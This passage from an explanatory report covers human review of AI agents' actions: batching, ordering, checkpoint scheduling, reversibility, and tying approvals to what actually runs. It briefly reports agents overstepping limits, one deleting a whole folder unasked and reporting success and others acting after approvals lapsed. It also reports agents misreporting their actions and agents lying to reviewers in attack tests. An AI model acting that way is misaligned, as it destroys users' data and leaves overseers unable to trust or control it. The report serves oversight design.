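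Position made a substantial difference for the corner case. For the missing `break`, the difference was smaller and could easily be chance. Position may matter less for the missing `break` because it stands out when the neighbouring cases all have one. Finding the corner case requires comparing the code with its documentation, which someone skimming the last file would be more likely to skip. This explanation is a guess based on only two defects.

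Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, say that Fregnan's participants were 64% more likely to detect bugs in the first file than in the last. This misquotes the original result, which is that the *odds* of finding the corner case were 64% lower when its file came last. The odds (successes to failures) were 34 to 22 when the file came first and 18 to 32 when it came last. In terms of probability, participants were 69% more likely to find the corner case when its file came first, so the misquoted figure happens to be close, but only for one of the two defects.

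Participants also kept the first file on screen longer than the last, for an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1. Yet about three-quarters said that a file's position hadn't affected their ability to find the defects. People who approve an agent's actions may also not notice that they read the bottom of a list less carefully, so asking them is unlikely to reveal the problem.

Fregnan and colleagues found the same pattern in everyday work. They examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 open-source projects, of which 26,685 had review comments. Files later in the list received fewer comments, even after they allowed for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether the file contained tests. This supports the experiment but isn't enough on its own, because a reviewer may read a file carefully and have nothing to say.

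### Ten files and later bugs

Rahman and colleagues studied 330,343 pull requests, each changing at least two files, from 182 open-source projects to see whether size and position affect what reviewers miss in practice. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any particular file received a comment by about 8.7%. These reductions multiply, so if a file in a two-file pull request had a 50% chance of a comment, the same file would have about a 33% chance among ten files and a 16% chance among twenty.

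If comments were a good measure of careful reading, the smallest pull requests should have had the fewest missed bugs. Instead, Rahman and colleagues found the lowest rate of later bugs at about ten files:

| Files in the pull request | Share of files with a later bug fix |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Over 60% |
| 10 | 35.1% |
| More than 20 | Over 59% |

They suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context, while very large ones overwhelm them. If so, a batch of an agent's actions could also be too small. But the data are much weaker than you would expect from the number of pull requests.

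Nobody knew which bugs the reviewers had missed, so Rahman and colleagues used a proxy. For each file in a pull request, they looked at the next pull request that changed it. If that later pull request contained a commit (a saved set of edits) that changed the file and had a word such as "bug", "fix", "error" or "crash" in the commit's description, they counted the earlier review as having missed a bug.

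Two evaluators checked 384 commits and mostly agreed with the keyword labels, so the method identifies bug fixes reasonably well. Their agreement doesn't show that a bug was already there at the earlier review, or that the reviewer could have seen it. The fix might repair something much older or respond to a new requirement.

The percentages cover only the 756,814 files that a later pull request changed again. For 57% of these files, the next change was a bug fix. The calculation leaves out code that worked well enough to be left alone, so 57% is not the share of all files that had a later bug.

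The high rate among the smallest pull requests could come from projects and files that go through long series of quick repairs. Each repair touches two or three files, and the next change to the same files is another repair. The proxy would count these as missed bugs in small reviews, even if every reviewer had read every line. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for file complexity or how often files change, both of which are known to predict bugs.

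The dip at ten files is also suspiciously deep, given that size was only weakly associated with later bugs overall. Many routine ten-file changes in a few large projects could produce such a dip. Rahman and colleagues warn against treating ten files as an ideal.

Their result for file position has a similar weakness. The share of files with a later bug fix rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. But only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so part of this small rise may come from the size of the pull request or the kind of work that needs so many files.

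The study is more useful as a warning against treating review comments as evidence that bugs were caught. Files that later needed a bug fix were slightly more likely to have received comments than other files. Reviewers may have sensed which files were difficult without finding all the bugs in them. Someone checking an approval process should be equally careful with signs of activity, such as the number of questions a reviewer asks, because they don't measure how many harmful actions the reviewer caught.

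### From lines of code to actions

The experiments with known defects suggest that people reviewing an agent's actions will probably catch a smaller share of mistakes when a batch is long and complicated, especially mistakes that involve several actions. They may also pay less attention to the end of the list. Both effects depend on general limits of memory and attention, and neither seems specific to code.

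The numbers from code review don't carry over to batches of agent actions, because the length of a batch depends on how much of each action is shown. Suppose a team applied the 200-line limit to the supplier job. At one line per action, all 40 actions would fit easily, but the limit would also let the reviewer approve 200 deletions at a time. With four lines of evidence added to each action, the 40 actions would take up the full 200 lines. Ten emails shown in full, at 25 lines each, would exceed the limit.

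A limit on lines would also give the team a reason to remove information from the screen. In the experiment with four approval screens, people caught more harmful requests when they could see the exact arguments and the history of the run. Including that information makes a batch of 20 actions longer than 20 raw commands, but it may well make the batch easier to judge.

Converting by time gives different answers again. At 20 seconds an action, a reviewer could review 180 actions in SmartBear's 60 minutes. At 33 seconds, roughly the decision time with the most informative screen, the reviewer could review 109. Neither number is well supported, because SmartBear derived the 60-minute limit from the same questionable line counts and backed it with general claims about concentration.

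Actions also vary more in importance than lines of code do. One action might correct a postcode, while another deletes a database. Programmers usually have other protection too, since tests may catch a defect after the review and a later change can repair it, but an approved email goes out at once. Baum's reviewers had a catch rate of 35% on large changes, which might be tolerable for one check among several but would be alarming for the only one.

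How much the items in a batch interact probably matters more than how many there are. Breast screening specialists lose little or no sensitivity over long batches, but they can judge each woman's images separately. The parts of a code change often make sense only together. A batch of an agent's actions can resemble either case. A reviewer might handle 22 corrections to suppliers' addresses in one list, because they are independent and alike. Six deletions that refer to one another could require more thought than all 22 corrections.

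Code reviewers in these experiments also worked through a few unfamiliar changes in one session. Someone who approves an agent's work every day knows the job better but can become habituated, as reviewers of AI-written pull requests may have done over several months. One-session experiments can't show whether familiarity or habituation would affect the catch rate more.

Batches of five to ten mixed actions are a sensible place to start. Larger batches save little extra waiting and risk the kind of drop in the catch rate that Baum and colleagues measured, so a team doesn't need to know the exact size at which reviewers begin to miss more. This recommendation comes from the waiting-time calculation, and no code review study has validated it for agents.

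### Keeping related actions together

The contents of a batch deserve at least as much care as its size. In earlier work on ordering code changes, Baum and colleagues proposed principles that apply easily to a list of actions. Related parts should be as close together as possible, ideally on the screen at the same time. Reviewers should get information before they need it and be able to understand how the list is organised.

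Their experiment tested whether a better order makes reviewing more efficient, but the result was inconclusive. They had estimated they needed at least 60 participants but had only 50. The principles are still plausible, particularly for delocalized defects, and a team can apply them with little effort. Developers want something similar. In Rahman and colleagues' earlier survey of 1,355 developers, only 10% thought alphabetical order was best, and 66% of reviewers wanted tools to group files that depend on each other or let them choose the order.

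For the supplier job, this means grouping the actions by purpose and then by the records they affect. If two of the corrections change bank details, the list could look like this:

```
A  Bank details                      2 actions
B  Deletions                         6 actions
     delete 1187  (duplicate of 3512)
     delete 3512  (duplicate of 1187)
     ...
C  Emails with an attachment         1 action
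D  Other emails                      9 actions
E  Addresses and tax numbers        22 actions
```

The two deletions that would remove a supplier altogether are now on neighbouring lines. The email with the price list is listed on its own, so the reviewer doesn't have to spot one attachment among ten similar messages. Each group also needs a different check. The reviewer compares bank details with a recent invoice, and for deletions checks whether each pair is the same firm. Di Biase's result is relevant here too, since a reviewer who isn't switching between unrelated tasks may be less likely to object to something harmless.

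Some actions belong in the same group even though their purposes differ. If the agent has to copy a phone number from a duplicate record before deleting the record, the two actions should be reviewed together, although only one is a correction. In such conflicts, Baum and colleagues favour keeping related parts together, even if the reviewer then gets some information later than is ideal. Splitting a group to reach a round number of actions would usually be a mistake.

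### Putting the risky actions first

The list starts with Group A because a wrong bank account could cost the most money, and ends with Group E because a wrong postcode is usually easy to correct. Fregnan's experiment supports putting the riskiest items at the top, where people are more likely to read carefully.

This mainly redistributes the reviewer's attention. If the bank details get more of it, other items probably get less, and a harmful action among the 22 routine corrections could become harder to catch. The tradeoff is worthwhile when mistakes at the top of the batch would do much more damage than mistakes at the bottom. If the last group also contains something serious, it would be better to review that group as a separate batch after a break.

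Requiring a separate decision on each item might also keep reviewers from neglecting the end of the list. In breast screening, where readers must record a decision for every woman, reversing the order of a batch made no detectable difference. Fregnan's participants could finish without recording anything about the last file. The two tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only a possible explanation for the different results.

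Fixed rules should determine which actions are risky, based on the tool and its arguments. Deletions, payments, changes to bank details and messages to people outside the organisation can automatically go near the top of the list. An agent that ranks its own actions may put its worst mistakes at the bottom. For example, the agent proposed action 37 because it mistook a live branch for a duplicate, so it would presumably rate that deletion as routine.

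The screen can list actions in a different order from the one in which they will run. For example, the reviewer can look at deletions first even if the agent will run them last. But when one action prepares for another, the software should move both up the list together and show which will run first.

An agent can also add a note to each group, as Cisco's authors did. SmartBear's favourable explanation was that authors found their own mistakes while writing the notes, and asking an agent to recheck its batch before submitting it could have the same benefit. The less favourable explanation is a greater concern here, because a reviewer who reads "removing six confirmed duplicates" may only check that there are six deletions. It would be safer for the software to show facts directly from the records, such as the date of each supplier's last order, which would make it obvious that the branch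 in action 37 was still trading.

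## Deciding where a long task should stop for review

When later actions depend on the results of earlier ones, a reviewer can't see the whole task in one list. The agent has to do some of the work first, and someone has to decide where it should stop for review. If it stops only at the end, one early mistake can spoil everything that follows, but if it stops after every step, the reviewer may spend as long checking the work as it would take to do the job themselves.

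### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat deciding where to stop for review as a scheduling problem. They look for the checkpoints that minimise the expected time to complete the task correctly.

In their model, unlike in per-action approval, the agent has already carried out some steps when it reaches a checkpoint. The user checks the result, such as the contents of a shopping cart, and the agent continues if it is right. If it is wrong, the user returns to the last confirmed state and inspects the steps one by one until they find the first error. The user then tells the agent how to correct it and waits while the agent redoes that step and all the later ones.

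Each step has some probability of success, and once a step goes wrong, every later state is wrong too. Suppose the user has confirmed the state after step i and the next checkpoint comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

```
T(i, j) =  confirm(j)
         + P(steps i+1 to j all succeed) × B(j)
         + sum, for m from i+1 to j, of
             P(first error is at step m)
             × [ diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m)
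                 + redo(m to j) + B(m−1) ]
```

The terms have these meanings:

- **confirm(j)** is the time the user takes to judge whether the state after step j is right.
- **diagnose(i+1 to m)** is the time the user takes to inspect each step from the last confirmed state up to the first error.
- **correct(m)** is the time the user takes to explain what went wrong.
- **redo(m to j)** is the time the agent takes to repeat steps m to j.
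- **B(j)** is the shortest expected time to finish from a correct state after step j, using the best choice of later checkpoints. After the final check, it is zero.

B(m−1) appears in the last line because the repeated steps can go wrong again. The formula leaves out the agent's first run through the steps, which takes the same time wherever the checkpoints are.

The software finds the best checkpoints by dynamic programming, working backwards from the end of the task. With one step left, the only option is to check at the end, which gives the first value of B. With two steps left, the software uses that value to compare checking after the next step with checking only after both. It keeps the faster option and moves back another step. A 40-step task has about 550 billion possible sets of checkpoints, but the software needs to evaluate only 820 intervals between consecutive checkpoints.

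### A two-step task

Suppose a task has two steps, each with probability p of success, and every confirmation, inspection and repeated step takes one unit of time. This leaves out correction time, which Zhou and colleagues note doesn't affect the best schedule because the user has to correct every error wherever the checkpoints are.

If the user checks each step, let A be the expected time for one step. The check takes 1 unit. If the step is wrong, the user spends 1 unit inspecting it, the agent spends 1 unit redoing it, and the user has to check again:

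```
A = 1 + (1 − p) × (1 + 1 + A)

p = 0.9:   0.9 × A = 1.2    A = 1.33    two steps: 2.67
p = 0.5:   0.5 × A = 2      A = 4       two steps: 8.0
```

If the user checks only at the end, let E be the expected time. An error in step 1 costs 1 unit of inspection and 2 of redoing, and then the user is back at the start. An error in step 2 costs 2 units of inspection and 1 of redoing, which leaves a single step to check:

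```
E = 1 + (1 − p) × (1 + 2 + E) + p × (1 − p) × (2 + 1 + A)

p = 0.9:   E = 1 + 0.1 × (3 + E) + 0.09 × 4.33     E = 1.88
p = 0.5:   E = 1 + 0.5 × (3 + E) + 0.25 × 7        E = 8.5
```

At 90% success, checking only at the end is faster. At 50%, checking each step is faster. The two schedules take equally long when p is about 62%. (The figure of 8.5 assumes that the user keeps checking only at the end after a failure. Switching to checking each step at that point would reduce it to 8.25.)

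| | Confirming | Diagnosing | Redoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, check each step | 2.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 2.67 |
| 90%, check at the end | 1.22 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 1.88 |
| 50%, check each step | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 50%, check at the end | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 8.5 |

Checking each step adds 1 unit of confirmation work whether the agent is reliable or not. It saves 0.21 units of other work when the agent is reliable and 1.5 units when it is unreliable.

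Longer tasks follow the same pattern. For a 16-step image-editing task, the model places a checkpoint after nearly every step if the success rate is 70% or lower, and only at the end if it is 99%. If a few steps are especially error-prone, the checkpoints cluster around them.

### Checks along the way saved time

Zhou and colleagues based the model on a formative study in which eight people each supervised existing agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Six said that being able to take over at any time still left them unsure when to look. The most common fault was that the agent's log didn't match what the agent had done. For example, one log recorded a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9.

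People may get better with experience at choosing when to interrupt an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. The experienced users also let it run without approvals more often. But interrupting works only if someone is watching, and people can interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the agent being slow.

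In the main experiment, 48 people from a university community supervised a simulated agent on three kinds of task. They did each kind twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. On average, tasks took 13.54% less time with the model's checkpoints (228.86 seconds) than with the single check (264.70 seconds). Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

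| Task | Steps | Assumed success per step | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.44% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.46% |
| Cooking game | 16 | 93% | 15.64% |

Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. This is a good reason to make the first check early, especially since early errors often come from a misunderstood goal.

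Every run in the comparison contained exactly one planted error. At the assumed success rates, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checks would only slow those down. Other runs would have several. The average would be between 1.1 and 1.2 errors per run, so planting one was reasonable, but the saving in everyday use could differ.

The experiment doesn't show that intermediate checks are better than checking every step, because no group checked every step. Zhou and colleagues compared the two only in simulations, where checking nearly every step took longer than following the model's schedule. But the simulations used the same assumptions as the model, so a different schedule could hardly have come out faster. Neither the experiment nor the simulations tested approval before each action.

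### How far apart to put checkpoints

Agents have improved since Zhou and colleagues estimated those success rates, but people also give them longer tasks. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler rule for a long task in which every step has the same error rate, e. The agent stops for a check after every k steps, and if the check fails, it repeats all k. A check takes as long as v steps.

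Spread over the whole task, checking costs v/k per step, which falls as the gap gets longer. Repeated work costs roughly e × k per step, which rises. When errors are rare, the total is lowest at about

```
k = √(v / e)
```

The table uses Zhao and colleagues' exact formula and assumes each step takes ten seconds. A check takes ten seconds if the reviewer is at the screen, and four minutes if the reviewer is busy elsewhere.

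| Error rate per step | Best gap, reviewer at the screen (v = 1) | Best gap, busy reviewer (v = 24) |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 3 steps | 8 steps |
| 1% | 9 or 10 steps | 38 steps |
| 0.1% | 31 steps | 143 steps |

Zhao and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on 16-step chains of arithmetic with an error rate of 4.9% per step. When a check counted as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work, the formula correctly predicted that checking every 4, 8 or 16 steps, respectively, would take the least total work of the intervals tested. A program did the checking and never missed an error, so the test supports the formula's arithmetic but provides no evidence about human reviewers.

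People usually take longer to do a check when there is more to read. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, checks took 38% less time on average when people had to consider only the most recent steps. If the total time for a check grows in proportion to the number of steps, the best gap between checks is a single step. Only the time that stays fixed, mainly waiting time, justifies a longer gap. Suppose the busy reviewer also needs 20 seconds to read each step. With a 1% error rate, the best gap then falls from 38 steps to about 24, even though each check takes longer.

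The agent can also save copies of its work between checks. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), which analyses this for ordinary computing, recommends saving a copy immediately after a successful check, so that there is always a sound version to return to. If saving is much quicker than checking, it makes sense to save several times between checks. A reviewer who finds an error can then send the agent back to the last copy made before the error occurred.

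Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, simulated tasks in which the user changed the instructions partway through. An agent that went back only to the first action that conflicted with the new instructions did about as well as one that started again, and it discarded only about a fifteenth as much finished work.

### When a check misses the error

These schedules assume that a check always reveals an error. Even in the formative study by Zhou and colleagues, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 tasks. In the cooking game, they noticed that something was wrong but expected the agent to fix it later, so they overlooked where the problem had started.

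Let w be the chance that the work is wrong when it reaches a checkpoint, c the catch rate and f the false rejection rate. If the agent tries again after each rejection, and each attempt is independent of the last, the share of approved work that is wrong is

```
             w × (1 − c)
-------------------------------------
w × (1 − c)  +  (1 − w) × (1 − f)
```

In the two-step task with 90% success per step, the share of wrong results before review, w, is 19% when the user checks only at the end. A perfect reviewer would approve no wrong results. With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers and no false rejections, 17% of approved results would be wrong, only slightly less than the 19% without a check. With the rates Hossain and colleagues measured for their best approval screen, 6% would be wrong.

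A schedule also looks faster when reviewers miss errors. A reviewer who approved everything would spend 1 unit on the two-step task instead of 1.88, and 19% of the finished tasks would be wrong. Zhou and colleagues report completion times and preferences, but not how many of the planted errors people missed under each schedule.

An error that gets past one checkpoint is also harder to find at the next, because the user searches only from the last confirmed state onward. Extra checkpoints give the user more chances to notice an error, but at a catch rate of 13.6%, it would take five independent checks to make catching it more likely than missing it. One person's checks of similar screens are unlikely to be independent.

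Zhou and colleagues suggest that software could update its estimate of the agent's success rate during the task, and ask for review less often as the agent proves reliable. This has the same weakness as learning standing rules from past approvals. If the software counts every approval as a success, careless reviewing will lead it to ask for even fewer reviews. The estimate should come from work that someone has checked independently.

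### Actions that need a check beforehand

The redo term assumes that the agent can return to the state before the error. Zhai and colleagues separate actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, from three kinds that change something. The agent can exactly undo the first of these, such as creating a file. It can only compensate for the second, for instance by sending a correction after a mistaken email. It can neither undo nor compensate for the third, such as a settled payment or the deletion of unique data without a backup.

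If an irreversible action goes against what the user wants, then by definition no method of recovery can fully satisfy them. A later check may reveal the mistake, but the agent can't redo the step, so the checkpoint has to come before the action runs, however reliable the agent usually is. Zhou and colleagues leave such mandatory checkpoints to future work.

Whether a stop is worthwhile still depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose an irreversible action is wrong 1% of the time, and stopping for approval adds 260 seconds of waiting and reading. If the reviewer catches 75% of mistakes, the stop prevents a mistake in 0.75% of cases, so it saves time on average only if a mistake would set the work back by more than about 9.6 hours (260 ÷ 0.0075 seconds). If the reviewer catches 13.6%, the threshold is about 53 hours. A stop may therefore not be worthwhile before sending a routine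 email, even though sending it is irreversible.

The check should also cover the work that led to the action. For the deletion in action 37, that includes the step where the agent matched the live branch with another record.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that each irreversible action also limits what the agent can correct later. Zhai and colleagues suggest restructuring tasks so that irreversible steps come late. If the agent can leave them all until the end, one checkpoint can cover them. As with batching, this isn't possible when a later step needs the result of an irreversible one, such as a supplier's reply.

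### Deciding what can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for undoing an action exactly:

1. There is a complete record of the earlier state.
2. Whoever is acting has the authority to restore it without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A backup of the supplier list would meet the first condition for a deleted record, but nothing could meet the third condition for the price list sent to Harlow Ltd.

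An action may not stay reversible, either. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also erased changes someone had made afterwards. A program that merged the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. This is another reason to keep checkpoints close together when other people are using the same data. The agent can easily restore the bank account number it replaced in action 2, but only until the accounts department pays an invoice.

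Many agents may not be able to undo much of what they do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back changes, and that methods for undoing effects in the outside world were even rarer.

How often an agent would have to stop depends heavily on its work. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, which would mean about eight stops in a task of 1,000 actions. Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of 536 tools (21%) in their hardest class to undo. Both figures can be right, because agents may rarely use the tools that are hardest to undo, and nearly half the calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering. The supplier job would need far more approvals than Anthropic's average suggests, because ten of its 40 actions are emails.

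Both figures also depend on uncertain judgements. Anthropic used Claude to make its ratings, and Waghmare and Sufi describe their own labels as drafts. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 of the other 73 classed the tool's actions as harder to undo. A team should therefore check how its own tools are classified, starting with those that send or delete something.

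The agent shouldn't decide whether to stop. In a test from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions escalated from archiving one file to permanently deleting everything in a folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all without asking and reported success. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system whose developer labels each type of action in advance. Actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, need the user's approval, while those that never are, such as scrolling, run immediately. For types that might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a separate language model decides whether to ask the user.

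*POLAR* (2026) tests a stricter approach, which blocks any call that can't be undone in an acceptable way. On simulated airline tasks, this approach improved the average score of four of the six agents tested. But a system that blocks every irreversible action can't do a job that requires one, such as emailing suppliers.

For the supplier job, the agent could make its corrections and deletions on a copy of the list and stop after the first five corrections. If it has misread the documents, it will probably repeat the mistake in the other 19. It would stop again before updating the real list and sending the emails, and show the reviewer its reasons for each deletion. If suppliers reply with new bank details, it needs a third stop before entering them, because otherwise someone could pay an invoice to the wrong account before the next check.

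## Making sure that what runs is what was approved

When a reviewer approves an action in advance, what runs may differ from what they approved. Suppose the supplier job's reviewer approves ten corrections at noon and the agent carries them out at two. By then the agent may have revised its steps, or a colleague may have updated one of the records, in which case the agent would overwrite newer information. The mismatch can also exist from the start if the agent made a step sound milder than it is, for example by calling a permanent deletion "tidying up".

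Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found 17 published security notices about such failures in three agent products, all since fixed. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, even though nothing had changed since it was given. In the other 5, the product still accepted the approval after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. Checking for later changes therefore isn't enough, though the notices don't show how often approvals fail in this way.

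### Record, show, compare, stop

One remedy is to record exactly what the reviewer approves, in a place the agent can't alter, and check every call against that record. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill built ASU (Agent Step-Up), which does this for single actions (*Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026).

When the agent proposes a call, a separate program called a gateway records the tool and all the arguments in a standard form. The standard form prevents false alarms, because two ways of writing the same file path produce the same record. For action 2 in the supplier job, a record might look like this:

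```
tool       update_supplier
supplier   1040   (version 17 of the record)
change     bank_account  "...8820"  ->  "...4471"
valid      once, until 17:00 today
```

The gateway then builds the approval screen from this record. Any explanation the agent adds appears in a separate box marked as untrusted. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent's call also includes a blind copy to an outside address. The agent's description mentions only the boss, but the gateway's screen shows both recipients in its title.

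After approval, the gateway runs the call it stored. If the agent submits the call again with different arguments, the gateway refuses it and nothing runs. The agent then has to propose the new call and wait for a fresh decision. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar gate, which checks before each action that every part of the authorisation refers to the same recorded action.

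Matching the arguments doesn't show whether the data has changed, so the example includes a version number. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking the approval again when the action takes effect, to confirm that nobody has withdrawn it, that the facts it relied on are still true, and that any steps it depends on are finished.

All these conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose a reviewer approves a change to version 7 of a record, and someone then edits the record, making it version 8. The reviewer approves the change again for version 8 but later withdraws that approval. Only the approval for version 7 is still live, so no live approval covers the current version. Software that checked separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version could still let the change through, because the first approval meets one condition and the second meets the other.

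Rechecking the facts would stop the double deletion in the supplier job, even if the reviewer had approved both deletions, because record 3512 would already be gone when the agent tried to run action 39. It would not stop action 2, because the outdated account number is the one the reviewer approved.

Agents can't be relied on to check this themselves. Santos-Grueiro gave five language models tasks in which an approval could lapse partway through, and stated the rule about approvals in the prompt. When nothing alerted the models to the lapse, all five mostly went ahead without valid approval, even when they could have checked whether the approval still held. A timely notice prevented nearly all such actions by GPT, Claude Fable and Claude Sonnet, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

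In a separate set of coding tasks, a service that checked only whether the files were unchanged published all 12 changes whose approval had been withdrawn, while a service that also checked the approval published none. The check added less than a millisecond on average.

### Terraform's saved plan

Programmers have for years used Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for managing servers and other computing infrastructure, to make sure that the changes they run are the ones they approved. A user describes the infrastructure they want in a configuration file, and Terraform works out which changes would produce it. The user can save these changes as a plan, review them and apply them later.

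According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, the saved file contains:

- a copy of the configuration and the values of its input variables
- Terraform's record of the infrastructure before the change
- each planned action, with the values before and after it
- a list of values that Terraform can't know until it makes the change

The file can also contain passwords in plain text, so a team has to protect it. Any record of approved calls needs similar protection if the arguments include secrets.

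In HashiCorp's tutorial, the user edits one setting, and the plan shows "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". Terraform can't update that setting in place, so it deletes the object and creates a new one. Someone who approved a description such as "update the key" might not expect a deletion.

When the user applies the saved file, Terraform performs only the listed changes. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform doesn't ask for confirmation first, because it treats passing the file as the approval. The user can't add planning options, since the file already contains the decisions they would affect. Terraform ensures that the changes match the file, but it can't verify that anyone read it. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends that teams automating the process allow only one open plan at a time, or else link each approval to a particular plan.

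A Terraform plan that the user doesn't save is only a preview. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* warns that the final effect may differ if the infrastructure changes in the meantime, and advises checking the final plan again. An agent that shows a reviewer a list of actions and later generates the calls from scratch also gives the reviewer only a preview.

Terraform also checks whether a saved plan is out of date. Each time it updates its record of the infrastructure, it increases a serial number. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, this number must be the same in the plan and in the latest record. If it isn't, Terraform won't apply the plan and the user has to make a new one. HashiCorp's online service discards such plans automatically, and may also discard plans that nobody confirms within a few weeks, according to HashiCorp's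 *Run modes and options*.

This check covers Terraform's own record, which may not match the real infrastructure. If someone changes a server by hand, the serial number stays the same. HashiCorp's *Provisioning Infrastructure with Terraform* even describes being able to carry out the approved changes from a saved plan after the real infrastructure has changed as useful. For the supplier list, the version numbers should come from the database itself, so that they also reflect colleagues' edits.

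Some values can't be matched against the plan because they aren't known when it is approved. When Terraform creates a server, the cloud provider chooses its identification number, so the plan shows "known after apply". HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle* requires a value that was known in the plan to be identical when Terraform makes the change, but lets an unknown value become anything of the right type. This is usually fine for a server's identification number but would be dangerous for a bank account number taken from a supplier's reply, so the reviewer should approve important values like that once the agent has filled them in.

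### Matching a plan written in prose

An approved batch contains the arguments of every call, so software can check that the calls match it exactly. A sentence in a plan, such as "email affected suppliers", doesn't specify those arguments, so either someone first has to turn it into limits that software can check, or a person or language model has to judge whether each call fits it.

"Affected" could mean the suppliers whose details are doubtful, everyone whose record the agent corrects, or the owners of duplicate records. The agent can settle this before approval by listing the suppliers it means. For the supplier job, the step could become:

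```
tool          send_email
recipients    the 10 listed suppliers, at their addresses
              on file when the reviewer approves
text          the approved request to confirm details,
              with only the supplier's name filled in
attachments   none
copies        none
maximum       10 emails, one per supplier
valid         until 17:00 today
```

The software fixes the email addresses at approval because another step in the plan changes supplier records. It can then compare each call with the limits:

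| Proposed email | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved text to a listed supplier | Runs |
| Approved text to an eleventh supplier | Stops for approval |
| Second email to the same supplier | Stops for approval |
| Price list attached for Harlow Ltd | Stops for approval |
| Listed supplier, but at a corrected address | Stops for approval |

The reviewer has to decide at the last stop because the software can't distinguish a good correction from a bad one. The stop may well be unnecessary, since the corrected address could be right.

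These limits work because the emails are nearly identical. If the agent had to answer ten different questions from suppliers, the department couldn't use fixed text. It could still limit the recipients, attachments and number of emails, and have a person or a language model judge the wording. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tend to offer only one alternative to constant permission requests, automatic judgement by AI, which users can't always control. They also found few research systems that combine precise rules and predictable enforcement with little work for the user. Turning a prose plan into limits takes the user some work, although the agent can draft the limits for the reviewer to check.

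Some plan drift is harmless or even useful. An agent may find a better way to do the job after starting, as the experiments on replanning showed. With limits like these, the agent can send the emails in a different order or leave one out without asking. It has to ask only when a revised step goes outside what the reviewer allowed.

### Limits on totals

A series of actions can exceed what the reviewer intended even if each one is allowed. A reviewer who approved payments of up to $50 may not have intended to allow ten of them, which would total $500. The software therefore has to track both the number of actions and the total spent.

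In ASU, a reviewer can choose "allow similar" when approving an action. The resulting permission fixes the recipient, account, file path and web address, and lets only an amount or some text vary within a limit. It also has an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total.

ASU also limits the combined actions of a user's agents. By default, they need a new approval once they exceed five actions or $200 within ten minutes, not counting read-only actions. In simulated tests with ten $50 payments, the payments always went through without this limit and never did with it.

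The same default would interrupt the supplier job at the sixth correction if the agent worked quickly, so the department would have to set limits that suit the job. Even then, a few allowed actions can together do something forbidden without exceeding any limit on counts or amounts, as in the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues.

### What the tests of ASU showed

Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials in which an attacker controlled the agent but not the gateway. In some trials, the attacker tried to use an approval for something other than the approved action. This always worked when approvals weren't tied to particular actions, and never worked against ASU. The design should achieve this regardless of how carefully anyone reads what they approve.

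The approval screen's results depend much more on the reviewer. The researchers used 609 pairs of ordinary tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, an agent security benchmark, and had the agent lie about what it was doing.

| Simulated reviewer | Screen | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the action with the task | Agent's description | 54% |
| Compares the action with the task | ASU's record | 3% |
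| Believes the agent's explanation | ASU's record with the explanation | 54% |
| Believes the agent's explanation | ASU's record without the explanation | 5% |

The comparing reviewer never makes a mistake, so the fall from 54% to 3% is the most a better screen could achieve here. The remaining 3% were actions that the rules allowed without approval. A reviewer who believes whatever the agent writes benefited from the record only when the explanation was absent.

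The researchers also asked 15 language models to act as reviewers. The models refused 30% of 23 harmful requests when they saw the agent's description, and 98% when they saw ASU's record. They also refused 16% of harmless requests with the record and none with the description. Most of these false refusals occurred because the models objected to placeholder text in the test emails. Without those objections, the false refusal rate would have been about 2%.

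Kodathala and colleagues used simulated reviewers instead of people, and had to assume how often those reviewers would miss things. They say the study doesn't show how often people catch attacks. Their "careless" reviewer approved without reading 30% of the time, which may be too low, given that Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

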